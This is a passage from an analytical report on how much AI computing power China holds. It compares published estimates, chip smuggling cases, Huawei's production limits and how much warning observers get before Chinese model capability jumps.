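A statement can also look more damaging to whoever made it than it was. Warren's letter cites a Bloomberg report that a Chinese AI company had disclosed to Beijing $92 million of servers with banned Nvidia chips. The disclosure gave American investigators a lead, but owning such chips is legal in China. Documents like this are useful because companies write them for readers other than American investigators, such as regulators, lenders or job applicants.

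Legal penalties make lying riskier, but they also encourage people to say very little. In his House interview, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The chairmen who published that count have their own aim of passing export-control legislation before the end of the year. A guilty plea is usually more specific than testimony, though a defendant who hopes for a lighter sentence may tell prosecutors what they want to hear. Anonymous officials and chip dealers risk much less if they exaggerate.

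### Loose definitions and deception

Many wrong figures come from careless wording rather than lies. The claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s may have been a misunderstanding, as heise online's *DeepSeek* suggests, because the H100, H800 and H20 all belong to the Hopper generation. China's official computing total is also ambiguous because its meaning depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Before accusing anyone of lying, an analyst should check whether the figure is correct under some ordinary definition.

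Deliberate deception usually takes more effort. Differences in definitions can't explain the work of labeling AI servers as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur airport, or of building the thousands of replica servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case.

Huang's denials are harder to classify. By "no evidence" he could have meant that Nvidia had found none itself, which was at least conceivable in May 2025. He repeated the denial on 20 November 2025, six weeks after the New York Times published its investigation of Megaspeed and on the same day that the Justice Department announced arrests over exports of AI technology to China.

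## How well published estimates have held up

Estimates of China's AI compute published since April 2025 range from about 5% to 15% of the world total, and from about 1.1 million to 4.6 million H100 equivalents. Analysts can test these estimates only against one another and against information that became available later.

The highest total comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and ServerNews reported it in October 2026.

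| Estimate | Published | Method | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | April 2025 | List of known AI supercomputers | Systems located in China | 15% of listed performance |
| Epoch AI, by owner | April 2026 | Chip sales divided among buyers | Legal Nvidia and AMD purchases, Huawei chips | Just over 5% of world compute, or about 1.1 million H100e |
| Epoch AI, with smuggling | Late April 2026 | The same, plus a smuggling model | The same, plus smuggled chips | About 1.8 million H100e (1.4–2.7 million from the smuggling range alone) |
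| ChinaTalk, supply | April 2026 | Count by channel | All chips in China, plus rented ones | 2.8 million H100e (1.8–4.8 million) |
| ChinaTalk, demand | April 2026 | Count of AI workloads | Whatever Chinese AI runs on | 2.8 million H100e (1.9–5.6 million) |
| Epoch AI, by imports | October 2026 | Customs and production data | Chips delivered to China or made there since 2022 | About 10% of world compute |
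| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | Count by channel | All chips in China, plus rented ones | 4.6 million H100e |

These shares measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The 15% is China's share of known supercomputers, the 5% is its share of purchases, and the 10% is its share of deliveries and production. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, quotes the 15% as Epoch AI's estimate, probably because Epoch AI hosts the supercomputer data. A reader who compared it with Epoch AI's 5% and 10% could wrongly conclude that China's share had fallen by two-thirds and then doubled within eighteen months.

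### ChinaTalk's count, channel by channel

ChinaTalk's supply-side count is the easiest to examine in detail because it gives a figure for every channel. The table compares it with Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025.

| Channel | ChinaTalk, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | About 1.1 million, including Huawei |
| Huawei | 701,000 | Included above |
| Nine smaller Chinese chipmakers | 204,000 | Not counted |
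| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 660,000 |
| **Subtotal: chips in China** | **1.8 million** | **1.8 million** |
| Rented chips abroad | 1,026,000 | Not counted |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 million** |

ChinaTalk is most confident in its estimate of legal imports, which ranges from 395,000 to 570,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Nearly half of that computing power came from almost 1.5 million H20s, and another quarter came from just 116,000 H800s.

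ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate of 2024 smuggling as one H100e, although CNAS had assumed about a third were slower A100s. This error adds about 1% to ChinaTalk's total.

The figure for rented chips comes from a simulation based on known and suspected sites. The largest is a cluster in Johor that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance. ChinaTalk then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered sites, so part of the million is a guess.

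ChinaTalk's overall range is probably too wide. The low ends of its ranges for the separate channels add up to 1.8 million, and the high ends to 4.8 million. The total would reach either extreme only if every channel were at the same end of its range. If the errors are unrelated, a 90% range would be more like 2.2 to 4.0 million. Some errors may even offset each other. For example, a Megaspeed server that turns out never to have left Malaysia should be subtracted from the smuggled total, but it might need to be added to the rented one.

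### How much disagreement is left

The matching subtotals of 1.8 million H100e are slightly below the two million implied by Epoch AI's smuggling report. Much of the agreement between the subtotals comes from shared data, so it is weaker evidence than it appears.

ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia's legal sales and Huawei's chips from Epoch AI's data, so if Epoch AI has the price of an H20 wrong, both ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's totals are wrong. The rest of the match between the totals is luck, because ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate is 208,000 H100e lower than Epoch AI's, but ChinaTalk adds 204,000 H100e for smaller Chinese companies. Epoch AI's sales data leaves those companies out because it covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

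The import-based share is a better check because it starts from customs records instead of Nvidia's revenue. Adding smuggled chips raises Epoch AI's 5% to 8–9%, and adding the smaller Chinese chipmakers raises it to 9–10%, close to the import-based share. The periods don't quite match, though, because the import data runs into 2026.

The Institute for Progress's estimate of 4.6 million H100e includes about a million for rented chips. That leaves 3.6 million in China, twice the end-2025 figure, but growth since then could explain most of the difference. In the first ten months of 2026, Huawei's expected output would add about 730,000 H100e, and smuggling at its 2025 rate would add 400,000. The licensed H200s add 40,000 to 80,000, and the million graphics cards that Chinese companies reportedly bought add 150,000 to 300,000. Together, these additions would bring the total in China to 3.1–3.3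 million.

Matching the scope helps least for rented compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of 9 million. The upper bound is that high because American cloud providers hold about 16 million H100e and don't publish how much Chinese customers use, not because that much rental is likely.

China has far less compute than the United States under every definition the published estimates use. Epoch AI's import data implies a sevenfold gap. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) starts from a gap of about sixfold, counting all the compute Chinese firms can use. The Institute for Progress puts the gap in training compute at 16-fold.

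### Do ChinaTalk's two methods confirm each other?

Two ChinaTalk writers worked separately and compared results only after finishing, so neither adjusted his estimate to match the other's. Their agreement is still weak evidence, because the demand-side figure depends heavily on the assumption that 20% of chips are in operation.

The two calculations also contradict each other on rented chips. The demand-side article assumes that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time. At that rate, the million rented H100e in the supply-side article would do as much work as about 564,000 running continuously. But the demand-side article estimates that all Chinese AI work, on every kind of chip, is equivalent to only about 271,000 H100e running continuously. Either Chinese companies rent far less than a million H100e, or they leave most of what they rent idle, or they use much more AI than the demand-side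 article estimates. Idle chips seem the least likely explanation, since somebody is paying to rent them.

So the second estimate of 2.8 million adds very little support to the first, though it does make a total of 10 million look unlikely.

### How many chips can Huawei make?

Estimates of the chips inside China differ most on domestic production. Estimates of Huawei's 2026 output range from 155,000 H100e, the low end of Feith's range, to about 2.3 million.

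The high estimates tend to come from counting dies. SemiAnalysis conservatively put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading foundry, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. But the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count need only about 1.9 million dies, at two per 910C and one per 910B. Huawei obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC, which could have covered all of those chips, so its past output is a poor guide to what Chinese factories can produce.

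But a die can't work without memory, and AI chips normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. Before American controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascends. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

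The table shows how Epoch AI reached its estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026. The H100e figures are based on Epoch AI's speed for each chip and add up to slightly less than its own total of 880,000.

| Memory | Chip | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, more available memory | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, and some smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
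| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Much of the dispute may again be about what to count. Counting chips with Chinese HBM gives 120,000 H100 equivalents. Adding the 950PR, whose memory is probably also Chinese, raises the total to 500,000. Feith's range of 155,000 to 400,000 falls between these two figures. Counting dies and ignoring memory will give millions of chips.

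Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million units fits the available evidence best, but it has less independent support than it seems to. Epoch AI notes that the Wall Street Journal reported the same number, but that was Huawei's own shipment forecast. Half of Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 units of the 950PR, also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

Output in 2027 will be a better test, because Huawei will have to manage without the stockpile. Epoch AI thinks Huawei would reach about a million H100e a year by 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. If Huawei ships several million chips in 2027, either Chinese memory production has grown much faster than Epoch AI expects or a lot of memory is being smuggled. In Rhodium Group's scenarios with strict American controls, the gap between the United States and China in 2030 is 17-fold if Chinese production grows slowly and fivefold if it grows quickly.

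### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300 equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% to be legally imported H200s and 25% to be Huawei chips made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad through front companies. At 2.5 H100e per B300, his forecast total is about 800,000 H100e.

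| Source | Forecast, H100e | Best current estimate, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 480,000 | 40,000–80,000 on the mainland by November |
| Huawei chips made in China | 200,000 | 880,000 for the whole year, including some with foreign dies |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad | 120,000 | 220,000–550,000, smuggled chips only |
| Total | 800,000 (375,000–1.5 million) | 1.1–1.5 million |

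Grunewald's H200 forecast was too high by a factor of between 6 and 12. His own *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 have entered the mainland. He didn't foresee that Beijing would keep the chips out, though he wasn't wrong about how many American rules would allow or how many Chinese companies would want. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong, if they are really there, already exceed his forecast.

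The current estimate for smuggled chips is rough. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in public statistics for 2026. The server imports China records from Taiwan are worth 75 times the server exports Taiwan records to China. This is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, China's country-of-origin rule would produce a gap even if all the trade were lawful. The prices are more convincing. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is what AI servers cost. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy 220,000 chips, equal to 220,000 H100 equivalents if they were H200s or 550,000 if they were B200s.

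The actual total may well end up inside Grunewald's interval, near the top, even though he got the sources badly wrong. China received far fewer H200s than he expected, and more chips from Huawei and smugglers made up the difference. His categories also did not include export-compliant graphics cards. The forecast would look successful to a reader who checked only the total, but it would have misled anyone who used it to plan for a large inflow of H200s to mainland data centres.

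Other forecasts have had mixed results. In late 2023, CNAS found little smuggling but expected larger schemes to follow, and they did. ChinaTalk described three scenarios for the end of 2026, in which China would need about 5, 11 or 22 million H100e depending on how fast AI use grew. The Institute for Progress's figure of 4.6 million H100e is closest to the slowest-growth scenario.

### Corrections and late discoveries

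Estimates of past chip stocks also change. On 15 April 2026, nine days after launching its data on chip owners, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice. The correction cut the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. It barely changed China's share, but the error was about as large as China's entire stock of legal and Huawei chips in the same data.

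Two weeks later, Epoch AI added its estimate of smuggled chips. This immediately raised its total for China by about 60%, although the chips had arrived over the previous two years. Anyone who compared data downloaded in mid-April with data downloaded in May, without reading the list of changes, would have seen what looked like a large, sudden inflow.

Discoveries of smuggling usually push estimates up. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after prosecutors announced the Super Micro case. In December, Nanos and colleagues estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That is about 1 million H100e if they are all H100s and 2 million if they are all B300s, compared with Epoch AI's median of 660,000 through 2025. Chips that arrived in 2026 may explain some of the difference, but outsiders can't check how much because SemiAnalysis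 keeps much of the underlying data for paying customers.

Later evidence can also shrink a known case. Nvidia now says it has found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips at other warehouses. If so, the total for Epoch AI's list of known cases falls from 282,000 H100e to about 171,000. There is reason to doubt Nvidia's claim, because Grunewald cites a report that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. The Super Micro case looks firmer than before. Grunewald calculates that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts. They reportedly went to a firm in Bangkok, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity.

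Chinese officials probably changed how they count computing capacity in the second half of 2025, either by including more data centres or by counting them differently. Tao gives 788 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic for June 2025 and a projection by IDC of 1,037 for the end of the year. A government speech, which a reader posted in reply to ChinaTalk's article, put the year-end figure at 1,590. A rise from 788 to 1,590 would mean China added about 810,000 H100e in six months. Huawei's output and smuggling together probably added only about 500,000 in that time, even on Epoch AI's figures, and Nvidia was selling almost no AI chips legally in China.

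Forecasts for 2027 are especially sensitive to policy changes. The Institute for Progress expects China's compute to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100e, with rented chips supplying 1.8 million of the increase. Since the American rule of November 2026, Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues. Some data-centre operators there with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, together with an end to H200 licences, would widen the gap with the United States from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. Separate forecasts for strict and lax enforcement would be more useful than an average of the two.

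## Warning time between chip arrival and a capability jump

Even an accurate estimate of China's chips is of little use to a government preparing for a more capable Chinese model if the model comes out first. Warning time is the interval between the first public signal of a compute influx and the first capability jump that the influx makes possible. Counting from the day the chips arrive:

- warning time = (installation + training + post-training + time to release) − (delay before someone publishes the first signal and observers understand it)

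Suppose a developer needs two months to install its new chips, two to pretrain a model, one for post-training and one to prepare the release. The model then comes out six months after the chips arrive. If a newspaper reports the delivery after two months, observers get four months' warning. If the delivery first becomes public in an indictment ten months after the chips arrive, observers learn of it four months after the model's release.

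The formula adds up the steps as if each began when the last one ended. Developers often start training before they have installed all their chips, so the real total can be shorter. The delay can also be negative, because an order or a leaked decision may become public before any chips arrive.

### How long signals take to appear

The delays in the table are approximate. They run from the event itself, such as a border crossing or a sale, to publication.

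| Source | When it comes out | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's monthly trade data | Second week of the next month | 1–6 weeks |
| China's monthly trade data by product and country | Around the 20th of the next month | 3–7 weeks |
| Malaysia's monthly trade data | Around the 20th of the next month | 3–7 weeks |
| Hong Kong's monthly trade data | Last week of the next month | 4–8 weeks |
| Nvidia's quarterly filings | About a month after the quarter ends | 1–4 months |
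| Press reports | No schedule | A few weeks to 2 years |
| US indictments | No schedule | 10 months to about 2 years |

Goods that cross a border on the first of the month take about four weeks longer to appear in trade statistics than goods that cross on the last day. China's delay is longest at the start of the year because its customs agency publishes January and February data together in March. A chip that enters China on 1 January can take eleven weeks to appear in the statistics.

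Nvidia's accounts come out later, but they can record an earlier stage of the process. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chipmakers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The finished servers still have to reach the buyer, and installing them takes weeks or months more. A sale can therefore appear in Nvidia's accounts before the chips are in use.

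Press reports vary the most in how quickly they appear. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times reported the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent within weeks. The Hong Kong stockpile took somewhat longer to be reported. If both the July testimony that Quaggin reported and the November story in AsiaOne are right, the delay was less than four months for nearly all the chips.

A purchase can take years to become public if nobody is looking for it. Asia Business Daily's *Brought in Through Indirect Channels as Individual Components* cites sources who said in December 2025 that DeepSeek had been buying Nvidia chips through indirect channels for two years. Lawful purchases can go unnoticed too. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek, had 1,000 GPUs in 2019, but CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* takes that figure from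 a 2023 interview with High-Flyer's founder.

Indictments come out last because prosecutors need evidence that will stand up in court. FDD (2026) dates the alleged Super Micro scheme to 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026. Officials knew sooner, and Epoch AI notes that the government put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment.

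Published data don't help until somebody works out what they mean, and this often takes longer than publication.

- China's server imports from Malaysia for 2024–25 were complete by about January 2026. Epoch AI published its comparison with Malaysia's figures on 17 September, eight months later.
- C4ADS (2026) published its count of restricted chips in Chinese procurement records on 9 September. The records it searched ended in mid-January, almost eight months earlier.
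- DeepSeek released the weights of its V4 models in April 2026. Researchers announced that they had found signs of Blackwell chips in them on 12 November, seven months later.

All three were the first analyses of their kind, so later ones should be much faster. An analyst who has a script for comparing Chinese and Malaysian customs records can rerun it the day new figures come out.

### How long it takes to build and train

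Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis exceptionally fast, and most of the dates are public. The company says it had 100,000 H100s running in early September 2024, 122 days after work started around the beginning of May. Nvidia said that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI finished pretraining Grok 3 in early January 2025 and released it on 17 February.

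The whole sequence took about nine and a half months: four months for building, four for pretraining and six weeks for everything else. Pilz and colleagues confirm that xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus, which had grown to 200,000 chips by March 2025. xAI was therefore adding chips and training models at the same time.

The project became public in June 2024, about a month after work began, which gave observers more than eight months' warning of Grok 3. A Chinese developer with smuggled chips would not announce its data centre, and its project might also be harder to date. Even for systems built with legal chips, Pilz and colleagues usually had to use the date when someone first reported the system, which they expect to be a few weeks to a few months after it began operating. An interval measured from that date will look too short.

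Only a few Chinese models have known dates for both the chips' arrival and the model's release. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were on sale for nearly seven months before the United States blocked them in October 2023, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. If DeepSeek bought its chips lawfully, it had them for 14 to 21 months before it released V3 in December 2024. But it used them for other work during that time, so the interval is a poor guide to how fast a developer could turn new chips into a model.

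DeepSeek's next main version, V4, is a better example. On 10 December 2025, Bloomberg Government summarised The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*. Six people had told The Information that DeepSeek was developing the model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells. The earliest confirmed smuggling of B200s, in the Super Micro case, dates from April 2025. If DeepSeek's Blackwells arrived between then and the December report, the company released V4 between four and twelve months after getting them.

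The public had about four months' warning of V4. A second signal came in late February, when Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported an American official as saying that DeepSeek had already trained the model and might release it as soon as the following week. DeepSeek released it in April, so the steps between training and release took at least five weeks, similar to the six weeks for Grok 3. DeepSeek used some of that time to give Huawei an early copy, so that Huawei could make the model run well on its own chips.

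Post-training can also be quick. Post-training V3 would have taken about two and a half hours on the cluster that trained it. Newer models get much more post-training, so allowing one to two months seems reasonable.

Fingerprints like those in V4's weights help to date the switch to newer chips at other companies. A model's weights start as random numbers that depend partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of those numbers survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* searched for the chip that would reproduce these traces and identified it correctly for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

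| Company | Last model started on Hopper chips | First model started on Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4, April 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 |

The gaps between these releases don't measure how long each model took to build. Unemployment Labs assumes that each of the larger training runs took two to three months. If so, MiniMax had probably begun training M3 on Blackwells by the time it released M2.7. A new model trained only on Hopper chips is therefore weak evidence that its developer has no better chips.

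A fingerprint also can't warn of the model it comes from, because researchers need that model's weights to find it, but it could warn of the next one. Six weeks before K3, Moonshot posted a coding model built mostly on Hopper-era weights, with one small part that matched a Blackwell chip. Anyone who knew how to look could have learned in early summer that Moonshot had access to Blackwells.

### The chips in Hong Kong

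The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are the easiest influx to plan for, because observers already know about them. They would have added 32% to China's stock at the end of 2025, which was roughly 1.9 million H100e based on Epoch AI's figures. By November 2026 the stock inside China had probably passed 3 million H100e, so the same chips would now add a little under a fifth.

Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H200s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, would perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 40% utilisation and reach 10²⁶ in 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take 293 days. At the 35% utilisation that DeepSeek achieved with V3, it would take 33 days with 100,000 chips and 11 months with 10,000.

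The United States has cleared individual companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, so a company using only its own allowance would need at least about 29 days to complete such a run. If all 600,000 chips were split equally among six companies, six runs of this size could finish in the same month.

The trip from Hong Kong to a mainland data centre takes only a few days, but installation time is harder to predict. 100,000 chips need 145 MW, not counting cooling, and few Chinese data centres are likely to have that much spare power. But the companies have known for months that their chips might be released, so they could have halls ready.

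The table assumes installation takes one month if a hall with power is ready, and four months if the company still has to fit one out. All figures are in months.

| | 100,000 chips, hall ready | 100,000 chips, hall not ready | 10,000 chips, hall ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Training to 10²⁶ operations | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Post-training | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Time to release | 0 | 1 | 0 |
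| **Arrival to release** | **3** | **8** | **12** |
| Warning if the press reports the arrival after one month | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Warning if customs data reveal it after two months | 1 | 6 | 10 |

If Beijing let the chips in, observers would probably have two to eleven months before the first model of this size. The low end deserves more attention than the middle because several companies would be racing each other, and only one of them needs to have a data hall ready.

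The first signal would probably be a leak about Beijing's decision, possibly before the chips shipped. In August 2026, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers that they could resume ordering, according to Tom's Hardware. A notice like that soon reaches many people, and some of them talk to reporters. If the news came out a month before the chips arrived, every warning time in the second-last row would be two months longer.

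An observer who relied on customs data could get much less warning, especially this winter. If the chips entered on 1 January 2027, Chinese customs would not publish the figures until about 20 March, less than two weeks before the fastest model in the table could appear.

A company might not wait for 10²⁶ operations either. With 10,000 chips, reaching that total would take most of a year, and the model could be out of date by the time it was finished. The company would be more likely to stop after three months, at about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It could also skip pretraining and use the chips for reinforcement learning on a model it already has. Moonshot did this to release K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3. For a company with a hall ready, skipping pretraining would cut the warning time in the first column from two months to one.

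### Gradual smuggling

Smuggled chips arrive in many small deliveries, so often no single influx can be detected. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100 equivalents in 2025, an average of 40,000 a month. That monthly average equaled only about 2% of China's stock at the end of the year.

A developer can train a leading Chinese model with far less than that. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells and that K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000, although its full range for K3 goes up to 8,000. At 2.5 H100e each, 3,000 Blackwells are fewer than smugglers brought in during an average week of 2025. Trade data would not reveal a purchase of that size, so the first signal is likely to be a press report that names the developer, as it was with V4.

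The Super Micro case shows how a warning can come after the model is ready. The servers that allegedly went to China in the three weeks to mid-May 2025 held perhaps 29,000 H100e. No evidence suggests that a single developer got them all, but if one had, it would have needed 101 days to train a model with 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation. With one month each for installation and post-training, the model would have been ready in late October, almost five months before the indictment came out in March 2026. With four months for installation and three for post-training and release, the model and the indictment would have come out at about the same time.

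Press coverage came sooner but was less specific. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that dealers in China had sold about $1 billion of restricted chips since April. Some of those chips may have been in Super Micro's servers. The report would have come three months before the imaginary model, but readers could not have told from it that anyone was assembling a large cluster.

### Rented compute abroad

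When a Chinese developer rents a cluster that is already running, there is no installation time and no hardware moves, so the only event is the contract. In March 2025, Chinese engineers carried training data to Malaysia, and Fortune reported the trip in June. If they had rented a cluster big enough to pretrain a model in one month and then spent another month on post-training, they could have finished about a month before the report.

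A new data centre gives much more warning because it takes time to build. According to Unemployment Labs, the Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwells were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance. These are equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, which would take 33 days to reach 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation. If installation had a month left when the report came out, and post-training took another month, readers had about three months' warning.

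Satellite images of a new site or a surge in Taiwan's exports to the host country could give even earlier warning, but neither identifies the tenant. A landlord could rent a site to American customers for a year and then to a Chinese developer, with no change visible from outside.

### Domestic output

A rise in Chinese chip production should be the easiest kind of influx to detect early, because it requires many steps. Memory is currently the main bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory makers increase production. Higher memory output is therefore the first signal to look for. Huawei then has to build the chips, sell them and install them, and Epoch AI assumes that installation alone takes about four months.

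Construction also gives some warning. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's Horinger site will grow from 81,000 H100e to 141,000 by early 2028. Huawei has to roughly double the site's IT power to get there, and satellite images can show the cooling equipment being installed. An observer who tracks memory and construction could reasonably expect a year or more of warning.

That estimate fails if Chinese companies already hold the parts. According to IFP, the US government learned of Huawei's TSMC dies only after Huawei had bought them, and analysts watching Chinese factories could not have predicted those chips.

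Outsiders may also learn of a domestic cluster only when its owner announces a model trained on it, which gives them no warning. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese delivery company Meituan that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia chips in the weights of Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which is consistent with the company's statement that it used only specialised AI chips. If the accelerators were as fast as Huawei's 910C, the cluster would have about 38,000 H100e, or 2% of China's stock at the end of 2025.

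| Route | First likely public signal | Warning in the examples above |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong chips released | Leak about Beijing's decision | 2 to 11 months, or more if the leak precedes delivery |
| Gradual smuggling | Press report that names a developer | −5 to +4 months |
| Rented compute | Press report, or a new data centre | −1 to +3 months |
| Domestic output | Memory production, new buildings | A year or more, but zero for a cluster announced with its model |

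### Hidden sites and unreleased models

On any of these routes, the public may never see a model that a company or government keeps for its own use. The capability jump then happens when post-training ends, so the formula no longer includes the time to release. In the middle column of the Hong Kong table, this shortens the warning from seven months to six. More importantly, without a release, observers can't tell when the warning period has ended. They might know that 100,000 chips arrived in January and still not know in December whether anyone had used them to train a new model.

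If the developer also hides the chips, the first public signal might be its use of the model, and the warning time would be zero or negative. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which examines ways to enforce an international AI agreement, finds that nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, though the larger size would be difficult to hide. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them, and many of the rest probably can be too. That leaves about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Even a tenth of that number could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month.

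Electricity use is the best clue to a hidden site, but it works poorly for small ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 MW, so a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which needs about 15 MW, would hardly stand out. A government could also avoid the public grid by generating its own power. Some aircraft carriers have nuclear reactors that produce power in the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s.

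### False alarms

Observers can get more warning by reacting to weaker signals, but they will also get more false alarms. One such weak signal is the surge in Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia, which more than quadrupled in the year to March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

Illustrative numbers can show how much a surge like this should change an observer's mind. Suppose that before seeing it, she thinks there is a 10% chance in any given quarter that a large influx is reaching China through the hub. She expects a surge in only 60% of quarters with an influx, because smugglers sometimes use other routes or false descriptions. She also expects a surge in 25% of quarters without an influx, because the hub is building its own data centres and buyers rush to beat new export rules. In 1,000 such quarters, she would see the following:

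| | Quarters | Quarters with a surge |
|---|---|---|
| Influx through the hub | 100 | 60 |
| No influx | 900 | 225 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **285** |

Only 60 of the 285 surges come with an influx, so a surge should raise the estimated probability of an influx from 10% to 21%. That justifies a closer look, but almost four out of five such surges would be false alarms.

How much a surge should raise the observer's estimate depends more on the possible innocent explanations than on the surge's size. In March 2025 buyers had an unusually good reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule was about to take effect. If no such deadline were near and the hub had few data centres under construction, the observer might expect an innocent surge in only 10% of quarters, and the same surge would raise her estimate to 40%.

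The 21% is the chance that chips are entering China. The surge is stronger evidence that Chinese developers are getting more compute by any route, because servers that stay in the hub may have Chinese tenants.

A second signal helps if it has a different cause. Suppose H200 prices in China also fall sharply, which she expects in half of quarters with an influx and a tenth of those without. About 30 of the true surges and 22 or 23 of the false ones would coincide with a price fall, and her estimate would rise from 21% to 57%. This assumes that nothing else links the two signals. But a rumour that Washington was about to relax its rules could lead dealers to cut prices and overseas buyers to place more orders in the same month.

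Waiting for a second signal shortens the warning time. In the fastest Hong Kong case, observers have two months' warning after a press report, but only one month if they wait for customs data to confirm it.
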